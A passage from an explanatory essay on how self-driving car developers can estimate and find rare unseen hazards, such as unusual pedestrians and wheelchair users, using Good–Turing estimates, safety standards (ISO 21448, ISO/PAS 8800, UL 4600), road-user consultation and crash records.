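For a self-driving fleet, the events might be situations that made a safety driver take over. If drivers report 2,000 takeovers in 10 million miles, and 120 kinds occur only once, about 6% of future takeovers will be of a new kind. That is about 12 per million miles, or 24 a week for a fleet that drives two million miles a week. At that rate, a company shouldn't remove its safety drivers yet, unless the car can handle most new situations by slowing down.

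More driving helps only if the unseen kinds aren't too rare. In the posture example, observing ten times as many people would leave practically nothing unseen. But if the same 0.5% of people were spread over 5,000 postures, each adopted by one person in a million, the unseen postures would account for 0.49% of people after 20,000 observations and still 0.41% after 200,000. Fixing each failure as it turns up would then barely reduce the number of new ones.

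The estimate has weaknesses that matter for pedestrians. It depends on how finely people sort the events, since "person in the road pushing a bicycle" can be its own kind or part of "person in the road". It assumes that future driving resembles past driving, which fails when a company moves to a snowy city. It counts only events that somebody noticed. It also treats harmless new events, such as a parade float, the same as dangerous ones, such as a child being run over.

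Good–Turing therefore can't find a hole. It helps a company decide, before launch, whether it has looked long enough.

### Known and unknown hazards in the standards

ISO 21448, a safety standard whose current version was published in 2022, covers cars that are dangerous even though nothing in them has broken. A typical case is a detector that works as built but doesn't recognise someone lying in the road. The standard divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers are supposed to find the conditions that trigger known hazards and reduce the risk from them. They then look for unknown hazards, with methods such as long road tests and randomised simulation, until the remaining risk meets a target they have justified.

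Reflective strips on black clothing would count as such a triggering condition. Before IIHS put them on a dummy, most of the industry presumably didn't know they were a hazard. Any manufacturer can now add them to its list of known hazards and test for them. The standard describes this process well, but a developer can't use it to work out which item of clothing to try next.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals with artificial intelligence in road vehicles and covers training data in more detail. Under it, developers should write dataset requirements based on where and how the car will operate, check the data against them, and revise the data when they fall short. This helps detect when a dataset is missing a group named in the requirements. If the requirements mention wheelchair users, a dataset that leaves them out, as the standard nuScenes classes do, clearly fails. But a dataset with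 no examples of people pushing their wheelchairs backwards can still pass if nobody thought to include them in the requirements.

UL 4600, a US standard for automated vehicles that Koopman helped to write, first appeared in 2020. A company following it writes a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, with evidence for each step. The standard contains long lists of prompts about hazards and common mistakes, and the company must address each prompt or explain why it doesn't apply. An independent assessor examines the case. After launch, the company must keep watching for hazards that nobody listed and correct the argument when events contradict it.

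Another problem with lists is that hazards combine. With ten yes-or-no conditions, such as night, rain and reflective clothing, testers can cover every pair with as few as six well-chosen tests, because each test covers many pairs at once. Six tests are practical even on a track, but they can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a child in a wheelchair at night. Testers also learn little from a single run about how often the car fails.

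None of the three standards sets a maximum miss rate for children, wheelchair users or any other group. Companies seldom publish their full safety cases, so outsiders can't tell how often these procedures have exposed a gap before launch.

### Asking road users and reading old crashes

The quickest way to find missing rare cases is to ask people who know them. A wheelchair user can describe in an afternoon how wheelchair users get over a high kerb, carry shopping or travel in the road when the pavement is blocked. The students who acted as wheelchair users in the Montréal car park might not have done any of these things. Developers could then film or simulate each case and count how often the system misses it, which consultation alone can't measure.

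The best-known example is Treviranus's test with a friend who travels backwards. The test was informal, but Treviranus ran it while the models were still immature, so it is one of the few public cases in which someone reported a gap before deployment.

The clothing tests came partly from the same kind of knowledge. AAA, which provides roadside assistance, tested the type of clothing that roadside workers wear. The people most exposed to a failure often have the strongest reason to look for it, but few of them have the facilities to run such tests.

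The advocates who commented on NHTSA's braking rule discovered that identifying a gap does not oblige anyone to close it. Consultation would have more effect if a company had to record each suggestion, either test it or explain why it didn't, and publish the result or explanation.

Developers can also draw cases from past crashes, even before they have a car on the road. A team that started from the statistics the NTSB's vice chairman cited after the Tempe crash would have put a person crossing mid-block at night near the top of its list. Developers could also use police reports and hospital records to find cases of people who were lying in the road or using a mobility aid, if someone recorded those details.

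Reviewing a company's own crashes can protect people only after the first victim has been harmed. It may not protect them even then, since the Delray Beach crash happened after the NTSB had published its findings on the Williston crash. Reviews that start from crashes also miss failures in which nobody was hurt, such as Waymo's school-bus violations.
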